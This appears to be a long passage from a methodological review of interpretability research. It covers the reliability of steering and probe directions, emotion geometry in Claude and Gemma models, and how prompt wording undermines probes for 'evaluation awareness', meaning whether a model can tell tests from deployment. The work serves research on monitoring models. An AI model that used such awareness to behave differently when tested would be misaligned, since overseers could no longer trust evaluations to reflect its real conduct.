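The vectors in the top row point largely in opposite directions but rank texts in much the same order, because both give weight to the number that varies most. The vectors in the bottom row are almost parallel, but their readings are unrelated. The cosine between two directions is therefore an unreliable guide to whether their readings would match on a particular set of conversations.

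### How much agreement to expect

Two extractions from equally good texts rarely give a cosine of 1, because each average contains sampling error. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for this with a split-half ceiling. It divides the extraction material in two, computes a direction from each half, and uses the cosine between these directions as the agreement to expect from two estimates of the same direction.

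In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured split-half agreement for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, each pairing a pleased message with an annoyed one. They used ten topics to choose a layer and randomly split the other fifteen topics into two halves 100 times. Across four models, the average cosine between the two halves' directions at the final token ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 in English, from 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa, and from 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba.

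Classifiers trained at the same layers still predicted sentiment better than chance. For one Gemma 4 model on Yoruba texts, accuracy was 62.5% even though the directions from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.10. A direction can also be reproducible but measure something other than sentiment. Said and colleagues rejected any layer where the sentiment direction overlapped too much with a direction for sentence length. Without that rule, the procedure would have chosen a layer for one model's Yoruba texts where split-half agreement was 0.94 but the extracted direction measured message length (its cosine with the length direction was 0.997).

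The ceiling also helps when the texts come from different sources. If the split-half cosines for two sources are $r_A$ and $r_B$, classical test theory predicts that two extractions of a single underlying direction have a cosine of about

$$\sqrt{g(r_A)\,g(r_B)}, \qquad g(r) = \frac{2r}{1+r},$$

where $g$ corrects for each half containing only half the material. With 0.5 for both sources the prediction is 0.67, so an observed cosine of 0.6 would be little reason to suspect two different directions. In Hausa and Yoruba, the direction from native writing had a median cosine of 0.34 with the direction from human translations of the English messages, and 0.40 with the one from machine translations. It rose to 0.76 when the researchers translated the native texts into English and back, but those texts are hardly independent of the originals. Said and colleagues caution that the assumptions behind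 the formula may not hold for activations.

The number of examples needed to extract a direction depends on the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations. For most of 36 datasets, 100 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.9 with the reference. The small samples came from the same 500 pairs, which raises the cosine. If the errors in different pairs are independent, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference corresponds to about 0.76 between vectors from two separate sets of 100 pairs.

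Changing the extraction method can reduce agreement between extractions more than changing the sample does. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* used 50 pairs of prompts for each of five traits, such as politeness, and computed both a difference of means and a first principal component from the same activations. In two models, the cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet both vectors had similar steering effects. This is consistent with the paper's argument that many directions are interchangeable for steering, but it would also happen if neither vector changed the output much.

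### Comparing whole geometries

When the two extractions come from different models, the cosine between their directions has no meaning. The lists may differ in length, and even if they don't, the 500th number in one model has nothing to do with the 500th number in the other. *Representational similarity analysis*, which neuroscientists use to compare brain regions responding to the same stimuli, gets around this by comparing relations within each set. For $K$ emotions, one computes the table of cosines

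$$S_{ij} = \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

for each model and then correlates the entries of the two tables, leaving out the diagonal and counting each pair once. For 171 emotions there are 14,535 pairs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that such a measure ignores any transformation that leaves the tables unchanged. With cosines, this includes turning all the vectors together or making them all longer.

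*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, works on a table of dot products. Let the rows of $X$ be the emotion vectors from one extraction and the rows of $Y$ those from another, each with its average row subtracted. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives the linear version as the left-hand expression below, which equals the right-hand one:

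$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F} = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top \rangle}{\lVert XX^\top \rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top \rVert_F}.$$

$\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries, and $\langle \cdot, \cdot \rangle$ multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The table $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of emotion vectors, so CKA is the cosine between two such tables. If $Y = XQ$ for some rotation $Q$, then $YY^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, and CKA is 1 even though the vectors have been rotated. Dot products grow with the length of the vectors, so long vectors count for more in CKA than in a comparison of cosines.

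Both measures reduce thousands of relations to one number. It can stay high while a single dimension inside the geometry moves or disappears.

### Valence and arousal in Claude and Gemma

Psychologists often arrange emotions on a plane, with valence along one axis and arousal along the other. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for these axes by computing the principal components of their 171 emotion vectors. They compared the components with human ratings of 45 of the emotions from a 1977 study. The emotions' positions on the first component correlated at 0.81 with rated valence, and their positions on the second correlated at 0.66 with rated arousal. The researchers computed the components without using the ratings, so the agreement did not come from fitting. They were not surprised by it and treated it as a sanity check, because they expected much simpler representations of the stories to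 show a similar structure.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on the pretrained-only version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories following the original design and recorded Gemma's activations at layer 31 of 46. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variance among the emotion vectors, against about 27% in Claude. It correlated 0.72 with valence (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.85), and the second component correlated 0.67 with arousal (0.48 to 0.80). Both intervals include the original values, but 45 emotions are too few to determine whether the two models differ on these correlations.

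The arousal result is fragile because it required all 171 emotions and late layers. When Hollowell recomputed the components from random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. He offers this as the reason Sun and colleagues, who worked with 27 emotions, found no single arousal component in three other models. With the sign of the component held fixed, the correlation was +0.44 at layer 16 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it stayed positive only from layer 27. Hollowell therefore does not count arousal as replicated.

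The instability probably has more to do with principal components than with arousal. The second and third components accounted for similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%, so a small change in the word list or the layer can mix them or swap their order. At layer 26, the second component alone had an absolute correlation of 0.41 with arousal, while the best combination of the second and third reached 0.71. The vectors already contained information about arousal, but the second component captured only part of it.

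Hollowell also compared the table of cosines at each layer with the one at layer 31. The similarity was 0.999 across layers 27 to 34. It was already about 0.89 in the first twelve layers, where the average correlation with arousal was only 0.23. The overall geometry can evidently be similar even when arousal, one of the two axes that psychologists care about most, is nearly absent.

Grouping the emotions gave less stable results. Hollowell sorted them into ten clusters with an algorithm that starts from random positions, and found that about a third of the assignments changed from one random start to another. On the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, pairs of runs on Gemma scored 0.69 on average. Runs on Gemma scored almost as high, 0.66, against the published clusters for Claude. The core groups of joy, anger and fear recurred, while words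 such as "infatuated" and "bored" moved between clusters. There is little sign that the two models group emotions differently, since ten sharp categories are a poor fit for a continuous arrangement.

However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories in both studies, even though Hollowell's replication used a different model to read them.

### Changing the writer and the layer

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, changed both. They had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion, and then had each model read both sets. The highest correlation between the first component and valence was 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma. It was at least 0.72 in all four combinations of reader and writer.

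For arousal, which model wrote the stories mattered more than which model read them. With Apertus's stories, neither model's second component correlated more than 0.21 with arousal at any layer. With Gemma's stories, the highest correlations were 0.45 for Apertus and 0.43 for Gemma. Because both models had higher correlations with Gemma's stories, an advantage for each model in reading its own writing can't explain the difference. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and bodily cues, but they have not tested this. The samples were also very small, with nine stories per emotion. The directions that Scherbakov and colleagues computed from eight examples per side were still far from stable. Small samples could explain why all the arousal correlations were lower than in Claude, but not why one set of stories gave much higher correlations than another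 of the same size.

These are the best values among dozens of layers, and the results depended heavily on the layer chosen. In Apertus, valence was nearly absent from the first component until halfway through the network, then rose sharply. In Gemma, the correlation was 0.75 or 0.83 at layer 16, depending on the stories, but fell below 0.14 one layer later and never rose much above 0.2 after that. At layer 28, two-thirds of the way through, it was 0.02 with one set of stories and 0.10 with the other, so a researcher who copied the original study's choice of layer would have concluded that Gemma has no valence axis.

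Yet Gemma's overall geometry hardly changed at that point. CKA was at least 0.73 between any two layers and declined smoothly as the layers got further apart. Van der Ben and colleagues also computed a valence direction at each layer and found that it changed from layer to layer. In Apertus, with its own stories, the absolute cosine between any two layers' directions was never above 0.49. They conclude that similar representations at two layers do not guarantee a shared valence direction.

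A rotation of all the vectors together would explain the low cosines and fit Henry's finding that directions turn between layers. It cannot explain Gemma's sudden loss of valence, because rotation leaves each emotion's position on the first component unchanged. Another contrast between the emotions may have become the largest source of variance, moving valence to a later component. The published correlations for valence cover only the first component, so they cannot confirm this or rule it out.

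*Gemotions*, an informal replication published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, adds a larger Gemma 4 model and a third story-writing model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite wrote 171,000 stories, which were run through a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B. The first component was valence, separating pleasant from unpleasant emotions, at all eleven layers tested. The second ran from "serene" and "nostalgic" to "stubborn" and "vindictive", which is not quite arousal. *Gemotions* interpreted the components from the words at their ends and did not correlate them with human ratings. Still, valence came first throughout, so its disappearance after layer 16 in the smaller model is not a general property of Gemma 4.

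### Reading, writing and numerical precision

Researchers can also take activations while the model writes about an emotion instead of while it reads. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares the two methods for 20 emotions. For reading, Jeong gave the model three prepared passages per emotion and used the activation at the last token. For writing, the model wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong used an activation from the middle of each. Each method was scored by the average cosine between its emotion vectors, with lower values meaning better separation. Writing gave better separation in all seven comparisons. In the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, the average was 0.36 for writing and 0.67 for reading.

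This score is a weak basis for preferring one method, because random directions would have an average cosine near zero and score better than both methods. A low average shows that the vectors differ, but not that they differ by emotion. It also doesn't show whether reading and writing produce the same geometry.

Jeong's next paper, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), addresses that question with representational similarity analysis, which compares models by correlating their tables of similarities between emotions. He first applied the same reading procedure to twelve models from six families. Among the instruction-tuned models of five families, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The pretrained version of the sixth, Gemma-3 1B, correlated only about 0.2 with every other model, including its own instruction-tuned version. Its activations on unrelated neutral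 sentences had an average cosine of 0.997 with each other, which leaves little room for emotions to differ. Jeong treats such a model as unmeasurable by this method rather than as having unusual emotions. He adds that shifting or rescaling its table of similarities cannot help, because neither changes a correlation.

Jeong then reinterpreted his earlier result. To save memory, he had run that study's two largest models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with weights rounded to 8 bits instead of the usual 16. Comparing reading at 16 bits with writing at 8 bits mixes the effect of the method with the effect of precision, so he ran the writing procedure again at 16 bits and correlated the tables of similarities from the different conditions.

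| What differs between the two extractions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing, both at 16 bits | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Settings of the writing procedure | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 16 or 8 bits, same writing procedure | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Reading at 16 bits or writing at 8 bits | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The settings include the number of prompts, the layer, the token, and what the emotional texts are contrasted with. Jeong argues that what had looked like one "method effect" has several sources, and that these settings matter even more than the choice between reading and writing. The bottom row shows what someone comparing two separate studies would see. For Mistral, it is higher than every row above it, so it cannot be used to estimate any single effect.

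The split is less clear than it looks in the table. The paper's text describes one of the conditions behind the settings row as an 8-bit run, but a figure caption describes it as a 16-bit run. If the text were right, the settings and precision rows would compare the same two extractions and could not have different values. The comparison of reading with writing also changes the token, layer rule and baseline, so it does not isolate the effect of the method either.

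The 16-bit writing procedure also chose the most probable next token every time, so running the same prompt ten times produces the same story ten times. With five prompts, an emotion's vector may rest on only five distinct stories. The paper gives no split-half ceiling, so we don't know how consistent the procedure's results would be on new prompts.

Precision probably has part of its effect through the text as well. A rounding difference can change one word, after which the rest of the story diverges. When Hollowell had Gemma 2 read the same stories at 16 and at 32 bits, the resulting vectors had cosines of at least 0.9998. Eight bits is a coarser approximation, so the two results are not directly comparable. But precision looks like a minor concern for researchers who extract from fixed texts at 16 bits or more.

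### Whether the readings agree

Few of these studies checked whether two extractions rank texts in the same order. Sofroniew and colleagues did, comparing their story vectors with their vectors for the present speaker's emotion in dialogues. On prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, the squared correlation between the two sets of readings averaged 0.66, or a correlation of about 0.8. That is good agreement given how different the stories and dialogues are, though both sets of vectors came from one model and one research group.

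Hollowell's evidence is less direct. He took readings on all 171 vectors for 831,703 tokens of ordinary text and chat, and correlated the readings for every pair of emotions. These correlations closely matched the cosines between the vectors, at 0.91. So in Gemma 2, directions that lie close together tend to respond to the same tokens. The invented example shows that this is not automatic. But the tokens came from the documents with the strongest readings, and the vectors all came from a single extraction.

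The evidence for repetition is therefore strongest for the geometry, particularly for valence, the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Valence reappeared across developers, model sizes and four writers when researchers looked at a suitable layer. Arousal reappeared only under some conditions. A single direction can be reproduced within one model and layer with hundreds of texts from one source, but it can change substantially if the source or the method changes.

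For someone who wants to monitor a model for desperation, the ranking of texts matters most, but it has been tested least. A second extraction could reproduce the whole map of emotions and still rank different conversations as the most desperate. Once both vectors exist, checking this only requires taking readings with each on the same new conversations and comparing the rankings.

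## How far a direction depends on the wording of the prompt

Two sets of stories can give different directions for the same emotion. Researchers build many other directions from instructions, and they have to choose how to describe the model's situation to it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined how that choice affects directions for "aware of being tested". With the same models, tasks and test items, rewording one paragraph of the prompt could make larger models look more aware or less aware.

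### Two studies that disagreed

In this research, *evaluation awareness* means information in a model's activations that distinguishes a test from ordinary use, or *deployment*. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method that two later studies followed. They used about 200 pairs of short prompts, one suggesting a test and the other deployment, and computed the difference between the mean activations for the two groups at every layer. They then measured activations along this direction for 400 new prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as testing and half as deployment.

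The score for a layer is the AUROC, the same detection score as in the AxBench comparison, where 0.5 is chance. Either end of the direction may turn out to be the "test" end, so Noël measures the distance from chance and takes the best layer:

$$s = \max_{l}\,\big|\mathrm{AUROC}_l - 0.5\big|.$$

A score of 0 means no separation at any layer, and 0.5 means perfect separation at one of them.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They found that the score rises with model size and described the trend as a power law. They left out Alibaba's Qwen models, whose results did not fit the trend, and cited reports that some benchmarks had leaked into those models' training data.

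Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen again and tested more sizes per family. Among six Qwen 2.5 models, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Google's Gemma 2 family, it fell steadily with size, from 0.756 to 0.586. Manek also found no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts.

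The two studies used different generations of Gemma and Llama, so their trends are not directly comparable. The chat template, the standard text that marks who is speaking, may be another explanation for the difference. In the earlier study, Chaudhary and colleagues found that changing the template of a 20-billion-parameter model substantially changed its score.

### Thirty-six directions for one concept

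Noël wrote six framings that present a prompt as part of an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use. One evaluation framing begins "You are operating inside a supervised trial environment" and goes on to describe human supervisors watching the session. The deployment framings include a private chat and an application that calls the model on behalf of its users. He wrapped each framing around the same task texts, identical down to the byte, and averaged the activations. If $a_i$ is the average under evaluation framing $i$ and $b_j$ the average under deployment framing $j$, the direction for that pair is

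$$v_{ij} = a_i - b_j,$$

which gives 36 directions for each model and layer. He then scored every direction on the 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset.

The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of these pairs, all of which use the evaluation framing about supervisors. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
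|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a production application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would report that awareness grows with size, but using the third would reverse that finding. The correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across all 36 pairs, with 21 positive and 15 negative values.

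A correlation over four points can make a trend look stronger than it does in the scores themselves. In the bottom row, the three larger models score almost the same, and the whole trend comes from the smallest one. Noël tested whether the trends were noise in the test items by splitting the 400 items into random halves and computing the slope for every framing pair on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for using half the items. Each pair of framings has a fairly stable slope on these four models, but this doesn't establish whether other models of the same sizes would follow it.

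The directions also changed with the wording. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed from separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. A researcher who tested reliability only by splitting the extraction material would therefore have missed the effect of wording. The two halves agree so closely because every task text has the same pair of framings, and the subtraction cancels most of what the task contributes. A single task text recovered a pair's direction with a cosine of 0.99, compared with only 0.14 for a single item in Manek's extraction material, where the wording varies from item to item.

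A cosine of 0.37 is still far above what random directions would give. Noël estimates that 27% of the variance among the directions is common to all of them, 40% is specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% is specific to the deployment framing. These shares predict a cosine of about 0.27 for two directions with no framing in common, and of 0.6 to 0.7 for two that share one. Averaging over six evaluation framings and six deployment framings would partly reduce the dependence on wording, and two such averages with no framings in common should have a cosine of about 0.7. These estimates don't establish whether the common part represents being tested or something else that all the evaluation framings mention.

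### Generalizability theory

Psychologists and educational researchers have long worked with scores that depend on the chosen method of measurement. In 1972 Cronbach, who had co-written the paper on construct validity, and three colleagues published a general treatment of this problem, called *generalizability theory*. Classical test theory divides a score into a true value and a single error term, and generalizability theory further divides that error by source.

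Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, introduces generalizability theory with an imaginary writing test. Every person writes an essay on each of several topics, and every rater marks every essay. The persons are the *object of measurement*, since the test is meant to tell them apart. Topics and raters are *facets*, which are aspects of the procedure that could acceptably have been different. An investigator first collects scores under several conditions of each facet and estimates the *variance components*, which are the amounts that each source contributes to the variance of the scores.

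In Brennan's example, differences between persons contribute 0.25 to the variance. Topics contribute 0.06 because some are harder than others, and raters contribute 0.02 because some are stricter. The interaction between persons and topics contributes 0.15 because one person writes better about sport and another about politics, so changing the topic changes who scores higher. The interaction between persons and raters contributes 0.04, and the remaining 0.12 is left over.

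For ranking people, only the interactions and the remainder count as error, because a hard topic that costs everyone two points leaves the order unchanged. Averaging over more conditions of a facet shrinks the error from that facet. With $n_t$ topics and $n_r$ raters, the *generalizability coefficient* is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{p}}{\sigma^2_{p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pt}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pr}}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ptr}}{n_t\,n_r}},$$

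where $\sigma^2_p$ is the variance between persons, $\sigma^2_{pt}$ and $\sigma^2_{pr}$ are the two interactions, and $\sigma^2_{ptr}$ is the remainder. A coefficient of 1 would mean that a repetition with new topics and raters ranks everyone in the same way. With three topics and two raters it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02), or 0.74. A stricter coefficient, $\Phi$, also counts the differences in difficulty and severity as error. It applies when the level of a score matters and not just the ranking, and here it is 0.68.

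The formula also shows that adding topics is more worthwhile than adding raters. With one topic, the coefficient could not exceed 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15), or about 0.63, however many raters were used, whereas with one rater it could approach 0.86 as topics were added.

Noël applied the same analysis to his scores, with models in place of persons, framing pairs in place of topics, and blocks of test items in place of raters. For $k$ framing pairs and $n$ blocks of items,

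$$E\rho^2(k, n) = \frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mw}}{k} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{res}}{k\,n}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance between models, $\sigma^2_{mw}$ the interaction of models with framings, $\sigma^2_{mi}$ the interaction of models with items, and $\sigma^2_{res}$ the remainder.

### Why more test items barely help

Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in their scores. The coefficient was 0.018 for the usual design, which uses one framing pair and one sample of items. The interaction between models and framings was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between models and items.

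Unlimited test items would remove the last two terms in the denominator but leave $\sigma^2_{mw}$ unchanged. The coefficient could then rise no higher than 0.021, which means that the variance from the interaction with framings is about 47 times the variance between the models. Unlimited framings would remove that term, and the coefficient would approach 0.541 with the items used in the study. The interaction with items would still remain, so a larger test set would help, but only after the number of framings had been increased.

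The same disagreement appears without fitting a statistical model to the scores. Kendall's $W$ measures how closely several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Across the 36 framing pairs, the rankings of the four models had a $W$ of 0.07. In simulations of the same design with real differences between the models, $W$ was typically 0.74.

A common target for the coefficient is 0.80, but no number of framings would reach it with these models and items. Noël calculated that about nine framing pairs would be enough if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest, whereas current studies use one. That assumption is generous, because the published scores of these four models span 0.102 but their averages over all framings span only 0.023. Nine is also too low because his 36 pairs come from just twelve framings and are not independent. When the two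 sides of the contrast are analysed as separate facets, 56 evaluation framings are needed.

The coefficient could be this low even if the method were good. If the four models were equally sensitive to being tested, a perfect instrument would measure no variance between them, and the coefficient would be near zero. But equal sensitivity would not explain why changing the framing reorders the models so strongly.

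Existing studies could also be defended by narrowing their claims. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) emphasises that investigators decide what counts as error. If they declare a facet *fixed*, they give up generalising beyond the conditions they used, and the interaction with that facet becomes part of the signal. A study with one framing could then conclude that larger models separate these test items better under this wording, but not that larger models are more aware of being tested.

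The method involves other hidden choices besides the framings. Published descriptions do not specify which layers enter the maximum, whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces, whether to cut long prompts short, or how the prompt file encodes line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, each compatible with the published description, and included the version as a further facet. The version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. During the project, changing only the encoding of line breaks reversed the sign of one of his main results.

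### A direction without information about evaluation

Even a perfectly generalizable score can measure the wrong thing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data in which language models grade requests written by learners of English. All the simulated models shared a built-in bias towards longer answers, so the analysis counted the bias as part of the signal. Despite the bias, the grades had a coefficient of 0.93 and agreed well with those of simulated human raters.

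Noël looked for a comparable problem by building directions that should carry no information about evaluation. In Manek's extraction material, every question appears with two different answer letters. The direction is the average difference between the activations $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the two versions. Noël flipped a coin for each question to decide which version to subtract from which:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}.$$

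The prompts, the model and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, but the labels that gave the direction its meaning were gone. He repeated this 200 times for each of four Qwen2.5 models and each of two prompt layouts. Manek's published code contains both layouts but doesn't record which one produced the published scores.

On average, the meaningless directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published score. Their average exceeded the published score in two of the eight cases, both for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose published score was 0.190. One of the four models scored at least two standard deviations above its meaningless directions with one layout, and two others did with the other layout, so no model did with both.

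Part of the explanation is the choice of the best layer. Among 24 to 36 layers, one will usually separate the groups to some extent by chance. The test items also make separation easy, because those labelled "testing" are mostly artificial multiple-choice questions and those labelled "deployment" are real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. When two groups of texts differ this much, many directions will pick up some of the difference. If $\delta$ is the difference between the groups' average activations and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance within a group, a random direction separates the groups by $d'$ standard deviations, where on average

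$$d'^2 \approx \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

The number of dimensions cancels out, so a random direction can still separate the groups even in a very large space. Noël found an average AUROC of 0.60 for random directions at a single layer, compared with the 0.57 predicted by the formula.

Given this result, a score of 0.2 on these items is weak evidence until one knows what a meaningless direction would have scored. The result does not mean that 70% or more of each published score is false, because the contributions of chance and real information do not simply add up.

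Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the role of format in Llama 3.1 8B. She trained logistic-regression probes to distinguish benchmark questions from users' chat messages. A language model then rewrote chat messages as benchmark questions, for instance with four answer options, without mentioning a test. The probes classified 94.5% of these as evaluation, but rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect.

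Devbunova then trained the probe on both formats in both contexts, so that format no longer predicted the label. The new probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages, which shows that varying the format during extraction can remove the most obvious shortcut. It is less clear whether the probe detects evaluation, because it could have learned to detect where its examples came from. The conversational "evaluation" examples were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and the benchmark-style "deployment" examples all came from the rewriting model.

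### Objections and replies

Noël's main results come from four models with at most 7 billion parameters, which allow only a rough estimate of the variance between models. He therefore repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The OLMo-2 series comes from a different developer and goes up to 32 billion parameters. The table uses the same calculation for all three series, so its coefficient for Qwen2.5 differs slightly from the 0.018 in the main analysis.

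| Series | Models | Range of correlations with size | Positive correlations | Variance due to the model | Coefficient for one framing pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

In every series, the correlation between score and model size could be positive or negative depending on the framing, and the interaction between model and framing was always stronger than the one between model and item. The exact figures differ between series, however. In OLMo-2, the model accounts for a much larger share of the variance and the score rises with size in five of the six framing pairs, so it would be too strong to claim that the result depends entirely on wording in that series.

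In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested six larger models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using directions built from 16 pairs of prompts that announce either a real user or an AI evaluator. In every model, the best layer separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, and a random-direction control suggested that this separation was not a general property of the activations. But the evaluation prompts again came from a benchmark and the deployment prompts from real conversations. The study also used only one set of framings, so it can't show whether another wording would rank the models differently.

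Noël's framings may be unusually varied, and he concedes that the size of the framing component depends on the set he designed. But he points out that the correlations reported by both earlier studies fall within the range that his framings produce. Wording could therefore account for the disagreement between the two studies, but they also used different models, so his result does not show that wording caused it.

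The third objection is that the finding about wording rests on only one concept, evaluation awareness. Noël did not test refusal across framings, though he did compare refusal directions with meaningless ones, using harmful and harmless instructions. Across both concepts, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept were at least two standard deviations above their meaningless directions.

Noël's reanalysis reached different conclusions about the two earlier studies. Chaudhary and colleagues had found a correlation of +0.60 between score and model size. The correlation is still +0.56 after subtracting the score expected from choosing the best of many layers. Most of Noël's own framings also give a positive correlation. He could not run the stricter test with meaningless directions, because it would require new runs on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

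Manek reported that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. Noël found that many layers often have nearly equal scores. Drawing a new sample of test items typically moved the best layer by 26% of the network's depth, and by up to 83%. The shift Manek reported may be real, but the best layer is too unstable to establish it. Noël could check both claims only because both groups had published their directions or layer-by-layer scores.

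His data are also relevant to the decision to exclude Qwen. Smaller Qwen models outscored larger ones under 18 of the 36 framing pairs. Leaked test material should raise a model's score whatever the framing, so testing several framings could help distinguish contamination from an effect of wording.

### Open-ended and multiple-choice questions

Format also changes directions for concepts that have nothing to do with testing. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals. They gave four models a few examples of each relation and asked for the next answer. The prompts used three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

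A *function vector* is the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads that help the model answer correctly. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and the function vector is built from their outputs rather than from the whole residual stream. To find these heads, researchers corrupt the examples in a prompt and check which head's original output restores the right answer. Two function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, function vectors grouped by question format rather than by relation.

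Opiełka and colleagues then selected heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a *concept vector*. Concept vectors grouped by relation, although format still had some influence. In every model, the five best heads by this criterion included none of the five best by the previous one.

Steering the large Llama model towards the antonym of "salty" showed the difference between function vectors and concept vectors. A function vector from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those questions began with a bracket. The concept vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. However, concept vectors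 had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. A direction that stays the same across question formats may therefore measure a concept better but be less effective at steering the model towards it.

Vectors from differently worded prompts can also have similar effects overall but different effects on individual examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors from the same datasets but different types of prompt had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Many still matched on which datasets were easy to steer, with correlations above 0.8. Results for single examples matched much less consistently, and some pairs of prompt types were negatively correlated. An average over a dataset can hide such disagreement, which matters for judging whether a model was aware of being tested in one particular conversation.

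## Whether the direction follows the concept or the surface of the text

Averaging over many wordings removes what differs between them and keeps what they share. If every story about fear mentions a pounding heart, adding more stories, topics and rewordings will still produce a direction that responds to pounding hearts. Researchers could get the same direction every time they repeat the extraction. To find out whether it follows fear, they need texts that convey fear without its usual wording or use that wording without conveying fear, or a baseline that uses only the wording.

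### Sources of artefacts and their controls

Any regular difference between the texts with the concept and the texts without it can end up in the direction.

| Source of the artefact | Control | What a pass rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion words | Test on texts that convey the emotion without naming it | The direction needs the emotion word | It responds to other telltale words, such as "funeral" |
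| Topic | Use the same topics for every emotion | It encodes subject matter | It responds to the events that writers choose for each emotion |
| Length | Match lengths, or compute a direction for length and compare | Readings rise because texts are longer | Texts of equal length differ in detail or rhythm |
| Prompt format | Put the same content into several formats | It encodes one format | It encodes something that all the formats share |
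| Uneven spread of activations | Subtract each direction's usual reading, and run random directions through the same test | A constant offset produced the result | The baseline texts do not suit the texts under study |
| Flexible classifier | Train the same classifier on meaningless labels | The classifier memorised its examples | It learned a real regularity that has nothing to do with the concept |

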